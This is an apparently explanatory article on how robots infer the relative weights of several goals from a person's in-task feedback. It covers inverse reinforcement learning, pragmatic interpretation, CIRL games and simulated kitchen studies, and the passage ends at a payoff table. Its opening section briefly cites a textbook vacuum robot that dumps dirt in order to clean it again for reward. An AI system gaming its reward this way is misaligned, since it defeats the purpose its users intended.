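# How robots infer the relative importance of several goals from a person's feedback during a task

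## What a robot must infer, and why feedback is read as communication

A robot searching a damaged building may not know whether its user prefers a fast search or a thorough one. A faster search is less thorough, and the right balance depends on the person. A commander with three more buildings to clear before dark wants speed, while one who has heard knocking from the basement wants every room checked. Researchers in human-robot interaction use the term "value alignment" for the general problem of getting a robot to pursue what its user wants. One part of it is using in situ feedback to estimate how much each of several known goals matters to the user. In situ feedback means the signals a person gives during the task, such as an approval, a refusal, a push on the robot's arm or a remark.

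People find it hard to specify the numbers beforehand. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as a task where it is difficult to write down how to trade off one consideration against another. People also misstate what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again.

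### Features, weights and scores

For every plan, the robot measures how far the plan would serve each goal. These measurements are the plan's features. The goal weights are numbers for how much each goal matters relative to the others. The value function turns the two into a score, usually by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up:

value of plan = (weight on speed × speed) + (weight on care × care)

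In the damaged building, we measure speed as the share of the allotted hour left when the robot finishes, and care as the share of rooms it has looked into. A hurried user gives speed a weight of 0.8 and care a weight of 0.2, while a balanced user gives each a weight of 0.5.

| Plan | Speed | Care | Score for the hurried user | Score for the balanced user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick sweep | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
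| Full search | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The ranking of the two plans reverses when the weight on speed crosses 7/12, or about 0.58. To choose well here, a robot only needs to know whether the user's weight on speed is above or below that value.

The weights in this example sum to 1, as they do in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022). The researchers wanted the weights to express a trade-off, so that raising one means lowering another. Weights also depend on the units of the features. If the robot measured speed in minutes, the same person would need different weights. Adding up the weighted features assumes that the last room searched is worth exactly as much as the first. Yuan and colleagues' learning method can accommodate other value functions, but both the scoring formula and the learning step would have to change.

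### From behaviour back to weights

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward that would explain a given behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

If the user always picks the optimal plan, the robot can infer from the choice of the quick sweep only that the weight on speed is above 0.58. A weight of 0.6 explains the choice as well as a weight of 0.95. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch state more generally, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

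Real people, of course, do not always pick the best plan. The usual way to allow for this is the Boltzmann model, in which better options are exponentially more likely but never certain:

P(option | weights) = exp(β × value of option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The number β is the rationality coefficient. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) take the model from psychology and econometrics. They write that the person always chooses the best option as β approaches infinity, and becomes indifferent between good and bad options as β falls to zero.

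The robot can now keep a belief, meaning a probability for each possible set of weights, and revise it by Bayes' rule. After each choice, it multiplies the old probability of each set of weights by the probability that a person with those weights would have made that choice, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Suppose the robot starts at 50/50 between the hurried and the balanced user, sets β at 5, and sees the user choose the quick sweep. The hurried user would do this 79 percent of the time and the balanced user 38 percent of the time, so the belief in the hurried user rises to 68 percent. A second quick sweep raises it to 81 percent and a third to 90 percent. With β at 20, a single choice would have raised it to 89 percent, while with β at zero, no number of choices would change it.

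A robot learns faster when it assumes a more reliable user, but only up to a point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied this assumption in a simulation where one program demonstrated a task and another learned the reward from it. The learner did best when it assumed intermediate reliability. It learned nothing when it assumed pure noise, and when it assumed near-perfect choices, many different rewards predicted the same demonstration, as in the earlier example of 0.6 and 0.95. Occasional second-best choices are informative because their frequency depends on how close the options are in value.

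Researchers still use this approach. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies it to a robot arm that carries a coffee cup across a cluttered table. Each feature has its own coefficient, because a person demonstrating a movement may attend to some features and neglect others. The robot then asks for more demonstrations that focus on the neglected features. The arm's options are all the paths it could take, so the sum in the formula becomes an integral, which the program can only approximate by sampling.

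### What the person could have said instead

In the cases so far, the robot only observes what a person does, but feedback is something the person addresses to the robot. *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher H. P. Grice's classic account of what this changes, proposes that people in conversation expect one another to follow a cooperative principle, which is to contribute what their shared purpose requires at that stage. One part of it, the maxim of quantity, is to give as much information as the purpose needs and no more. Hearers rely on this to work out what a speaker left unsaid. Yuan and colleagues give the example of someone who says they like "warm" coffee. Hot is close in meaning to warm, but a listener concludes that the speaker does not want the coffee hot, because otherwise the speaker would have said "hot".

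Grice applied the idea to actions as well as words. He wanted to treat talking as one kind of purposive behaviour, and he illustrated the maxim of quantity with two people mending a car. If one needs four screws, he expects the other to hand him four, not two or six. This extension lets roboticists apply the theory to a button press or a shove.

A literal robot interprets feedback as if it came from a literal human, who responds to the goals without trying to inform the robot. A pragmatic robot assumes a pedagogic human, who chooses signals partly to teach it what matters, so it also treats the signals the person did not send as evidence.

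Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, expressed Grice's idea as a mathematical model. It was the original version of the rational speech act framework, which *Practical introduction to RSA* (2021) describes as recursive reasoning between speakers and listeners, with three layers in the basic model. The first layer is a literal listener who knows only what each word is true of. The second is a speaker who chooses words to inform that listener, and the third is a listener who reasons about that speaker. Frank and Goodman's speaker uses true words in proportion to how specific they are, so a word that fits one thing scores 1, a word that fits two scores 1/2, and so on.

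In the damaged building example, the robot has searched its first room, and the user can say "good" or "faster". "Good" would be true whether or not the user is in a hurry, while "faster" would be true only if they are. The robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely, and the user says "good".

The literal robot stays at 50/50 because "good" fits both users equally. The pragmatic robot considers what each user would have said. For the hurried user, "faster" scores 1 and "good" scores 1/2, so this user says "faster" two times in three and "good" one time in three. The balanced user can only say "good". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the user is the balanced one is then 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75 percent.

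This difference in belief changes what the robot does. Because the score is linear in the weights, a robot that has to choose now can average the possible weights according to its belief and take the best plan for that average. The literal robot's 50/50 belief gives an average weight on speed of 0.65, which is above the switching point, so it makes a quick sweep. The pragmatic robot gives the balanced user a 75 percent probability, which lowers the average to 0.575, just below the switching point, so it searches the whole building.

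People seem to reason roughly this way about words. Frank and Goodman showed participants small sets of objects that varied in two respects, such as colour and shape. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. Another group bet on which object a speaker meant by a given word. A third group did the same for a word they did not know, which measured how much each object stood out regardless of the word. The model's predictions correlated with the average bets at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. Easy cases, where the model predicted 0 or 100, raise the listener correlation a little; without them it is 0.87. These correlations are also for group averages, whereas a robot has to interpret one person.

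The theory of teaching has the same structure. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) describes a teacher who picks examples according to how strongly each would lead the learner to believe the right answer, and a learner who applies Bayes' rule assuming the teacher picks this way. Each rule depends on the other, so the solution is a fixed point, a pair of rules that further reasoning about the partner leaves unchanged. The 75 percent above comes from a single round of this reasoning. In a second round, the hurried user expects "good" to mislead and says it only one time in five, so the robot's belief that it has the balanced user rises to 83 percent. A third round raises it to 88 percent, and further rounds bring it slowly closer to certainty. The robot's designer therefore has to choose how many rounds to assume, and that choice affects how confident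 the robot becomes from the same feedback.

Some of the shift would happen even if the user weren't trying to teach the robot. A hurried user who picked at random between the two true words would say "good" half the time, and that alone would put the probability that the user is balanced at 67 percent. Only the shift beyond 67 percent depends on the user trying to be informative, and in the example this further shift leads the robot to do the full search.

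Shafto and colleagues tested their theory with a rectangle game. Eighteen students saw a rectangle on a screen and marked points to help an imagined learner guess where it was. After correcting for area, 87 percent of the points inside the rectangle were in the corners, and the points outside it were close to the boundary. Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with those points in the corners, but learners who had picked the points themselves did not tend to do this. So people drew different conclusions from the same kind of evidence depending on where they thought it came from, as the pragmatic reading requires. But no partner was present in any condition, and the teachers had nothing to do except teach, unlike a person in the middle of a task.

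Grice listed ways in which cooperation can lapse. A speaker may opt out, quietly violate a maxim, or be unable to be informative without going beyond the evidence. If the hurried user says "good" out of politeness, the pragmatic robot reads too much into the word and makes the wrong plan, while the literal robot learns nothing from it and makes the right one.

### A game in which only one player knows the score

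Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the person and the robot as two players in a shared world, in what they call a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game. Before the first move, one reward function is drawn at random from a range that both players know, but only the person sees which one. At each step, both players observe the state of the world, act, and observe what the other did. The world then changes, partly by chance, and both players receive the same reward, which depends on the person's reward function. Both aim to maximize the total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

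Because the person and the robot share a reward in a CIRL game, a robot that watches someone make coffee tries to help that person get coffee. If it simply copied the inferred reward as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn without instructions to do so, because both earn more when the robot knows the goal.

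Ordinary IRL assumes that the person takes the best available action as if no robot existed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show why such behavior can be a poor way to inform a partner. The person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51.

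A person acting alone should make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that assumes the person is acting alone will conclude only that staples are worth more than paperclips, and will make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, a robot that takes this as a signal that the two have similar values will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person's output is worth 0.02 less, but the pair's total rises by about 4.1. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), while a person acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

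This proves only that such games exist. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ran a grid simulation with 500 randomly drawn reward functions, in which demonstrations designed for the learner beat those of an expert acting alone on every measure. A program played the person throughout. Their best joint strategy also assumes that the two players can agree on it before the game begins, which the researchers concede is infeasible with real people. Fisac and colleagues later modeled the person as a teacher who makes Boltzmann choices rather than perfectly rational ones.

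### Learning while the task runs

Classic IRL works offline, learning from recorded demonstrations without time pressure. Yuan and colleagues contrast this with a robot that has to learn during the task, from feedback that is scarce because the user has other things to attend to. A method can need more feedback than most users would give. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, a 2026 conference paper, Li, Shi and colleagues simulated a person who keeps an estimate of what the robot believes. In a cooking task, this estimate took about 80 steps to converge on the robot's actual belief when the simulated person was highly rational, and about 260 when the person was much noisier. At the noisiest setting, it never converged.

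The robot must also compute quickly, because a person is waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that finding the best joint strategy in a CIRL game reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker who sees only part of the situation, and that the robot can summarise everything it has learned in its current belief. This is much easier than solving general two-player problems with hidden information, but such planning problems are still hard, so the robot needs approximations.

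The robot must also act before it is sure of the weights. When no more feedback will come, it should average them, as in the damaged building. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for a robot that has finished learning and works alone. While feedback is still coming, the robot's actions also affect what it will learn next, so a plan that looks slightly worse under the averaged weights may be worth trying because the user's reaction to it will be informative.

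Evidence from real people is more limited than the theory. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, searched for publications from 2020 to 2025 in which robots learn tasks from people's ratings, preferences, corrections or demonstrations. They screened 199 records and kept 20. The review also required, among other things, that a study measure both the human's effect on the robot and the robot's effect on the human, so 20 out of 199 is not the share of research that involves real people. Ten of the 20 studies were pilots with fewer than 25 participants, and only five were larger. Even the larger ones did not recruit the robots' eventual users. Much of the work used computer simulations or mock-ups, and just one study measured trust.

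Coroiu and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether it matters who starts the exchange. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted the contents of crates while a robot fetched and carried, and they gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether it kept enough distance. The system asked 21 of them for feedback after every third crate, while the other 23 opened the feedback form when they wished. The prompted group gave about nine responses per person and the other group about five, but 93 percent of the prompted feedback was positive, compared with 78 percent of the volunteered feedback. The volunteered feedback was also a much closer match to people's later answers about how safe they had felt, although the estimate of that difference is imprecise.

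This fits the communicative view, because someone who breaks off work to press a button usually has a reason. More mundane explanations are also possible. The prompts arrived just as people finished a crate, when they may have felt pleased, and the robot always stopped before a collision, so its distance was in a sense always "sufficient". The analysis left out four further participants who gave no feedback, but a robot on a real task would have had to decide what their silence meant.

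## Cooking with a hidden recipe: planning for a person who teaches

Each player moved only once in the office-supplies game, but most shared tasks take many moves. Each move the person makes advances the task and gives the robot information about the goal. Fisac and colleagues developed a way to plan for both effects together and tested it in a simulated kitchen called ChefWorld.

A person and a robot arm share three ingredients. The spinach can be absent or chopped, the tomatoes absent, chopped or puréed, and the bread absent, sliced or toasted. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toast. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toast and no spinach. Both can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast, so the person cannot finish either dish alone. The person knows which dish they want but cannot or will not tell the robot. The pair earns a reward only for making the intended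 dish.

### A choice rule, an update and a loop

The solution is based on a quantity called Q, the result the person and the robot can expect when each makes a given move. Q depends on the state of the kitchen, the robot's current belief, both moves and the recipe. The robot moves first in each turn. Fisac and colleagues assume that the person sees the start of the robot's movement and can predict the rest before choosing their own move.

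The person follows the Boltzmann model, with Q as the value:

P(person's move | recipe) ∝ exp(β × Q(kitchen, robot's belief, robot's move, person's move; recipe))

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". Because Q depends on the robot's belief, a move can be worth more when the robot is wrong about the recipe, since the move may correct the mistake. The person therefore teaches the robot, although teaching is not one of their given goals. The teacher in Shafto and colleagues' theory wants the learner to believe the right answer, whereas the cook in ChefWorld only wants the meal made and teaches only as far as that helps.

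The robot then applies Bayes' rule to the move it has seen:

new belief in recipe ∝ P(person's move | recipe) × old belief in recipe

The robot chooses its moves to maximize the average of Q over the recipes it still considers possible and the moves the person might make.

A Bellman equation ties these rules together. This is the standard equation of step-by-step planning, and it breaks the value of a move into what the move earns now and what can follow:

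Q now = reward now + γ × expected Q at the next turn

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. In ordinary planning, the rules for how the situation changes are fixed before the calculation starts. Here, Q at the next turn depends on the robot's new belief, which depends on the person's choice rule, which in turn depends on Q. The planner therefore works backwards from the last turn. At each turn it looks for a way for the person to choose and a way for the robot to interpret the choice that are consistent with each other, which Fisac and colleagues call a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. Finding one ends the regress in which the person thinks about the robot's belief, the robot thinks about what the person thinks it believes, and so on.

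### Why waiting can mean soup

In an example from Fisac and colleagues, the person wants soup, but the robot initially believes the person wants salad. On the second turn, the person waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot assumes that the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe. It does not work out what the wait means, and the pair never makes the soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it concludes that the person wants soup, and the pair finishes the dish. The person makes the same moves in both cases, so the outcomes differ only because the robots interpret those moves differently.

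Suppose, in a simplified version with invented numbers, that the robot assigns a probability of 25 percent to soup and 75 percent to salad. The person can add spinach or wait, and the robot then commits to one dish. If it chooses salad and the person hasn't added spinach, the robot chops the spinach itself. The right dinner is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and β is 5.

Someone who wants soup waits 99 percent of the time, because spinach would ruin the soup. Someone who wants salad and assumes the robot knows this does not care who chops the spinach, so they wait half the time. A robot that interprets a wait in this literal way raises the probability of soup only to 40 percent, so it makes salad.

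Now suppose the robot treats a wait as a request for soup, and the person knows it. Someone who wants salad would lose their dinner by waiting, so they wait less than 1 percent of the time. A wait then raises the probability that the person wants soup to 98 percent. The robot makes soup, as the person expected, so the robot's rule and the person's rule are consistent.

### Results with simulated cooks

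Fisac and colleagues also solved ChefWorld with four recipes, and the robot initially assigned each one equal probability. A program played the person throughout. The table gives the share of runs in which the pair cooked the right dish.

| Method | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pragmatic-pedagogic | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

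With a very noisy cook, neither method does much better than picking one of the four recipes at random. At a coefficient of 2.5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair already does as well as standard IRL does with a perfectly rational person.

The two rows differ in the person's behavior as well as the robot's reasoning. In the IRL row, the simulated person acts as an expert who ignores what the robot believes, while in the other row the person teaches. The gap between 46 and 97 percent therefore combines the benefit of a person who teaches with the benefit of a robot that expects to be taught.

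### Faster planning

Separating the two effects required a method that could solve the game for larger kitchens. The original method for solving a CIRL game uses one imaginary planner who, at every step, gives the person a complete rule saying which move to make for each possible recipe. With two ingredients, a cook has three moves, since they can prepare either ingredient or do nothing. With six recipes, there are 3⁶, or 729, possible rules. The robot also has three moves, so the planner has 2,187 options to compare at each step.

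Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a shortcut. The planner works backwards, so it has already worked out how the robot would respond to anything the person might do next. It can therefore calculate what each move is worth to a person with each recipe and predict which move that person will choose. It then only has to compare the robot's three moves. Malik and colleagues proved that the shortcut still finds the best strategy when the person is rational. It also works with any other model in which the person's choices depend on these values, including the Boltzmann model.

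With two ingredients and three recipes, the new method cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one solved the problem with six in 0.31 seconds. Adding a third ingredient made more difference than adding recipes. The new method then took five seconds, and the old one had not finished after two hours.

In this kitchen, a sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, and soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. In the best joint strategy, a person who wants soup prepares tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but preparing bread or meat could mislead the robot because soup uses both.

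Malik and colleagues then paired each kind of simulated person with each kind of robot, using three ingredients and four recipes. "Noisy" here means that choices follow a Boltzmann distribution.

| Simulated person | Pragmatic robot expecting a rational person | Pragmatic robot expecting a noisy person | Literal robot expecting a rational person | Literal robot expecting a noisy person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
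| Teaches, rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Does not teach, rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Does not teach, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

Most of the gain comes from the person's teaching. When the person teaches, a literal robot that expects rational choices does as well as either pragmatic robot, perhaps because an ingredient that only one recipe needs is informative however the robot interprets it. When the person is noisy and does not teach, the literal robot that expects noise does best. The advantage of the pragmatic robot is therefore less clear here than in the first ChefWorld results. It is also important to know whether real people teach, and later experiments suggest they do so only some of the time.

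### Twelve people in the kitchen

In a study that Malik and colleagues called very preliminary, twelve people cooked with two virtual robots, one using the CIRL solution and the other using standard IRL. The participants were aged 18 to 25. Ten were men, and ten had a technical background. Each task had three ingredients and lasted two steps, with the robot moving first. The number of possible recipes ranged from two to five, and everyone did one task for each number of recipes with each robot. The researchers told participants which robot was a "student" that expected teaching and which was an "observer" that would learn by watching them do their best.

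Across all tasks, the CIRL robot succeeded somewhat more often, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 percent of the time. The two robots performed about equally with two, three or four recipes, and the CIRL robot was clearly better only with five. Ten of the 12 participants preferred it, and nine found it easier to work with.

The result for five recipes comes from 12 attempts with each robot. Participants also knew from the labels which robot was supposed to be learning from them, which may have affected the ratings. Many said they had behaved similarly with both robots. One described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible with either robot. This is some evidence that people teach without prompting, at least in a two-step task where it is easy to work out how to teach.

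### More than one way to understand each other

The simplified soup example has a second solution, in which the robot makes salad whatever the person does. The person's move then has no effect on dinner, so they have no reason to choose one move over the other, and the moves carry no information about what they want. A robot that is 75 percent sure the person wants salad is therefore right to make salad. The person's rule and the robot's rule are again best responses to each other, but a person who wants soup gets salad.

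A planner can at least identify this equilibrium as the worse one. Fisac and colleagues give an example with two equally good equilibria. A person can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. The robot could interpret the blue button as a request for the blue object or for the red one. Either interpretation works perfectly if both partners follow it, so the equations favour neither. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed the problem of several equally good strategies and left it for future work.

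The choice between the two systems is a matter of convention. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) adopts the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that solves a coordination problem. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on whichever convention stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. According to *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), focal points typically depend on labels that already mean something to both sides. Matching blue with blue feels natural because both partners see the colours. A pause in a kitchen has no such label, so a robot could easily compute one convention while its user follows another.

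Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use the literal human as the focal point. Their procedure starts with a person who ignores the robot and a literal robot that interprets this person's moves. It then works out what a person would do if they knew how the literal robot responds, and the real robot assumes its user acts this way. The literal robot has to act a little randomly. In the soup example, it usually makes salad after the person waits, but it makes soup slightly more often after a wait than after the person adds spinach. A perfectly rational person who wants salad will therefore add the spinach, even though the advantage is slight, so waiting becomes the signal for soup.

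In Lazarski and Fisac's own example, a person and a robot each add one block to a stack of two. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot is more than two-thirds sure they want the tall one. The person then cannot get a literal robot to build the wide shape. If they put a block at the side, which fits both shapes, the robot still considers the tall shape more likely and puts its own block on top. If they put a block on top, the wide shape is no longer possible. A pragmatic robot takes a block at the side to mean wide and a block on top to mean tall, so the person can indicate either shape.

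The researchers proved that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal strategy whenever every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. The office-supplies game fails the second condition because the person lost 0.02 by making the informative choice. The proof also assumes that the person approaches perfect rationality. Lazarski and Fisac checked their results by calculation on the block task, without human participants.

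### What full planning costs

When the conditions of that proof hold, the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of moves each partner has. In general, though, planning over the robot's possible beliefs is a PSPACE-complete problem, and nobody knows an efficient general method for problems in this class. Each planning step requires much less computation with Malik and colleagues' shortcut, but the problem is still PSPACE-complete.

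In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) handled much larger problems by first fixing a model of how the person behaves, then training an assistant to respond to it as well as possible, instead of solving for an equilibrium. The assistant had to help someone build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier studies of this kind had used fewer than 20 goals. A neural network predicted the house and the person's next action, and a search procedure used the predictions to choose the assistant's moves.

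The sixteen people who tried the assistant needed significantly fewer building actions with it than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. The first assistant also learned from corrections. When it built walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. So an assistant can make good use of a person's signals without calculating how the person adapts to it, at least when the goals are as structured as houses.

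The same project gives a reason to doubt the simulated cooks in ChefWorld. One of its models of the person, which made approximately Boltzmann choices aimed at finishing the house, predicted people's actions badly. It completed 79 percent of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25 percent. A model that combined planning with imitation of recorded players completed 26 percent.

### When the person misjudges what the robot believes

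In ChefWorld, the person's choice rule depends on the robot's belief, which no person can see. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the person can infer this belief from the robot's behaviour. They treat any errors as part of the noise in the person's choices. But someone who wrongly thinks the robot has understood will stop teaching, and that error is systematic rather than random.

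Li and colleagues' simulated person uses a particle filter to estimate what the robot believes. The filter keeps 100 guesses, or particles, about the robot's belief. After each turn, it updates every guess as the robot would update its own belief, then weights each one by how likely a robot with that belief would have been to make the move the person just saw. It then draws a new set of 100 in proportion to these weights, so guesses that better explain the move tend to become more common. The person uses this estimate to choose what to teach.

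The robot cannot see the person's estimate, so it uses its own true belief instead, on the grounds that the two will eventually agree. Because the method does not model the person's mistakes, the robot may, until then, misread moves the person based on a wrong estimate.

In ChefWorld, this method made the robot more confident in the true recipe than three alternative methods did, and it earned the highest rewards in the larger kitchens. Li and colleagues averaged ten runs for each result. Their simulated person took the robot's actions into account only with methods that provided for it, so, as in the first ChefWorld results, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the robot.

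A separate test deliberately started the person's estimate and the robot's belief apart, and ran for 500 steps. It varied the person's rationality coefficient.

| Rationality coefficient | When the person's estimate matched the robot's belief |
|---|---|
| 10 | about step 80 |
| 5 | about step 140 |
| 1 | about step 260 |
| 0.5 | never |

The main comparisons used a coefficient of 1 and lasted only 200 steps. This test needed more steps than that at the same coefficient, but the main comparisons may have started with the two closer together.

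Even when the person estimated the robot's belief accurately, that belief could be wrong. With a rationality coefficient of 10, the person's estimate matched the robot's belief sooner than with a coefficient of 5, but the robot ended up less confident in the true recipe. A person can know that the robot is undecided between soup and salad and still do nothing to settle the question. The robot learns the recipe only if the person keeps making moves that someone with a different recipe would be less likely to make. Li and colleagues suggest that highly rational people make fewer such moves, but they did not test this explanation separately.

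In these simulations, the person made a move at every step. Someone who gives only about five signals, like the volunteers in the virtual-reality crate experiment, will finish signaling long before step 80. Either their idea of what the robot believes must be roughly right from the start, or the robot must correct it quickly.

The robot can help by telling the person what it has understood. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, had people teach a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. Teachers tend to keep showing cards that fit the rule and neglect cards that would rule out alternatives. The learner tracked what the teacher probably thought it had learned. When this differed from what it had actually learned, it told the teacher what they seemed to be teaching and which alternative was still possible. In an in-person study with 30 participants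 analyzed, this feedback led people to choose more informative cards.

Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, studied a case in which a teacher's idea of what the robot knows goes out of date because somebody else has also been teaching it. One member of a household shows the robot where the mug goes, and another, who was not there, later teaches it the same thing. In simulation, teaching took about half as many rounds when the teacher knew exactly what the robot believed as when the robot chose its own questions. Switching between four teachers reduced this advantage.

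Their remedy is for the robot to say something true about its own belief that rules out as much as possible of what the teacher wrongly thinks it believes. In a study of 101 people who took turns with a simulated second teacher, robots that did this ended with beliefs closer to the true preferences than robots that said nothing or summarized their belief. In the rounds where the participants did the teaching, the targeted statements helped more than silence but no more than the summary. A plain summary may therefore give a human teacher much of the benefit, and the robot can produce one without modelling the teacher.

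### From one recipe to several weights

The recipe is one of several possible goals, so the robot's guess is either right or wrong. Small errors in estimating goal weights matter less. In the damaged building, a robot that estimates the weight on speed at 0.7 when it is really 0.8 still chooses the right plan, whereas a robot that mistakes soup for salad gets no reward.

Li and colleagues came closer to this case in their other test environment, GridWorld, where the simulated person has preferences over several features. The person and the robot move around a grid with marked points. Each point is worth plus 1 if the person likes it and minus 1 if the person dislikes it, and the reward elsewhere depends on the distances to all the points. The robot's error is the average distance between the preferences it considers possible and the true ones. This error fluctuated much more than the robot's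 belief had in ChefWorld, though their method still kept it lower than the alternatives did.

Malik and colleagues had also tried a task in which a Mars rover has to learn how much a scientist values each of several types of rock. Within two hours, their method solved a version with a five-by-five grid, four rocks and two steps per turn for each partner.

The number of possibilities grows quickly when the robot has to learn weights. Four positive weights that sum to 1, set in steps of one tenth, have 84 possible combinations. In the original way of solving the game, even a person who can only approve or refuse would have 2⁸⁴ possible rules for choosing a response based on the weights. Malik and colleagues' shortcut avoids listing these rules, but the planner still needs a value for each of the 84 combinations. Lazarski and Fisac's one-round guarantee cannot apply, because each combination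 would need its own signal and the person has only two, so the robot has to narrow the weights down over several rounds of feedback.

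## Coloured tiles: what happens when the person is not teaching

The gains in ChefWorld came from simulated cooks that the researchers had programmed to teach. A real user may be too busy to teach, or may not realise that the robot is learning, and the robot usually has no way to check. It learns less than it could if it interprets a teacher's actions literally, but it learns things that are false if it treats ordinary work as teaching. To choose between these interpretations, a designer needs to know how harmful each mistake is and how often people teach.

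### Walking for points and walking to teach

*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people doing a task with people who were also showing someone else how to do it. Participants moved across a small grid of tiles to a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were worth nothing. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe (0 points) or dangerous (minus 2 points per step), which gave eight possible reward functions. The feature for each colour is the number of steps on it, and its weight is 0 or minus 2.

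The researchers recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and excluded two whose data were incomplete. Everyone practised with all eight reward functions. In the main part, 29 people knew which colours were safe and played for points worth two cents each. The other 29 had the same information and earned points in the same way, but were also told that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. The different grid mattered because on the same grid the learner could have copied the route without knowing anything about the colours.

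The people playing for points took efficient routes. The demonstrators crossed several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones would have worked as well, and stepped back and forth between safe colours. They returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the players. Steps on safe tiles lost no points, so the two groups earned about the same number. The experiment therefore shows how people teach when they lose no points by teaching and have been offered money to do it. These conditions are more favourable to teaching than the middle of a rescue.

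Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of routes to a standard IRL algorithm, which recovered the weights more accurately from the demonstrators' routes than from the others. So a literal robot can benefit from teaching without recognising it as teaching.

### Two robots and two kinds of people

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, used the same routes to find out what happens when a robot is wrong about its user. (Their "pedagogic robot" is the pragmatic robot.) Their literal human follows the Boltzmann model, with the points still to be won as the value. Both robots start with a probability of one in eight for each reward function, and their guess at the end is the one they consider most probable. The pedagogic human chooses moves in the same noisy way, but with a different reward for each step:

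points for the step + κ × rise in the literal robot's belief in the true reward function

The number κ sets how much this person cares about teaching. If we ignore discounting, the teaching bonuses along a route add up to κ times the total rise in the robot's belief, so the person has little reason to keep teaching once the robot is nearly convinced.

Milli and Dragan illustrate the two kinds of mistake with a person crossing a park. The pavement is always open, but the robot has to infer whether the grass is off limits. If the grass is open, a literal human is equally likely to walk on either, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is open. If the grass is off limits, both keep to the pavement. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand and the robot sees the person on the pavement, the literal robot raises the probability that the grass is off limits to two-thirds,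 whereas the pragmatic robot becomes certain of it.

We can add some invented stakes. The robot now has to cross the park itself, and a short cut over the grass is worth 3 if the grass is open and minus 1 if it is not. Both robots take the short cut after seeing the person on the grass. After seeing the person on the pavement, the literal robot still takes it, because one-third of 3 is more than two-thirds of 1. The pragmatic robot stays on the pavement. The average results are:

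| Person | Pragmatic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | 1.5 | 1 |
| Does not teach | 0.75 | 1 |

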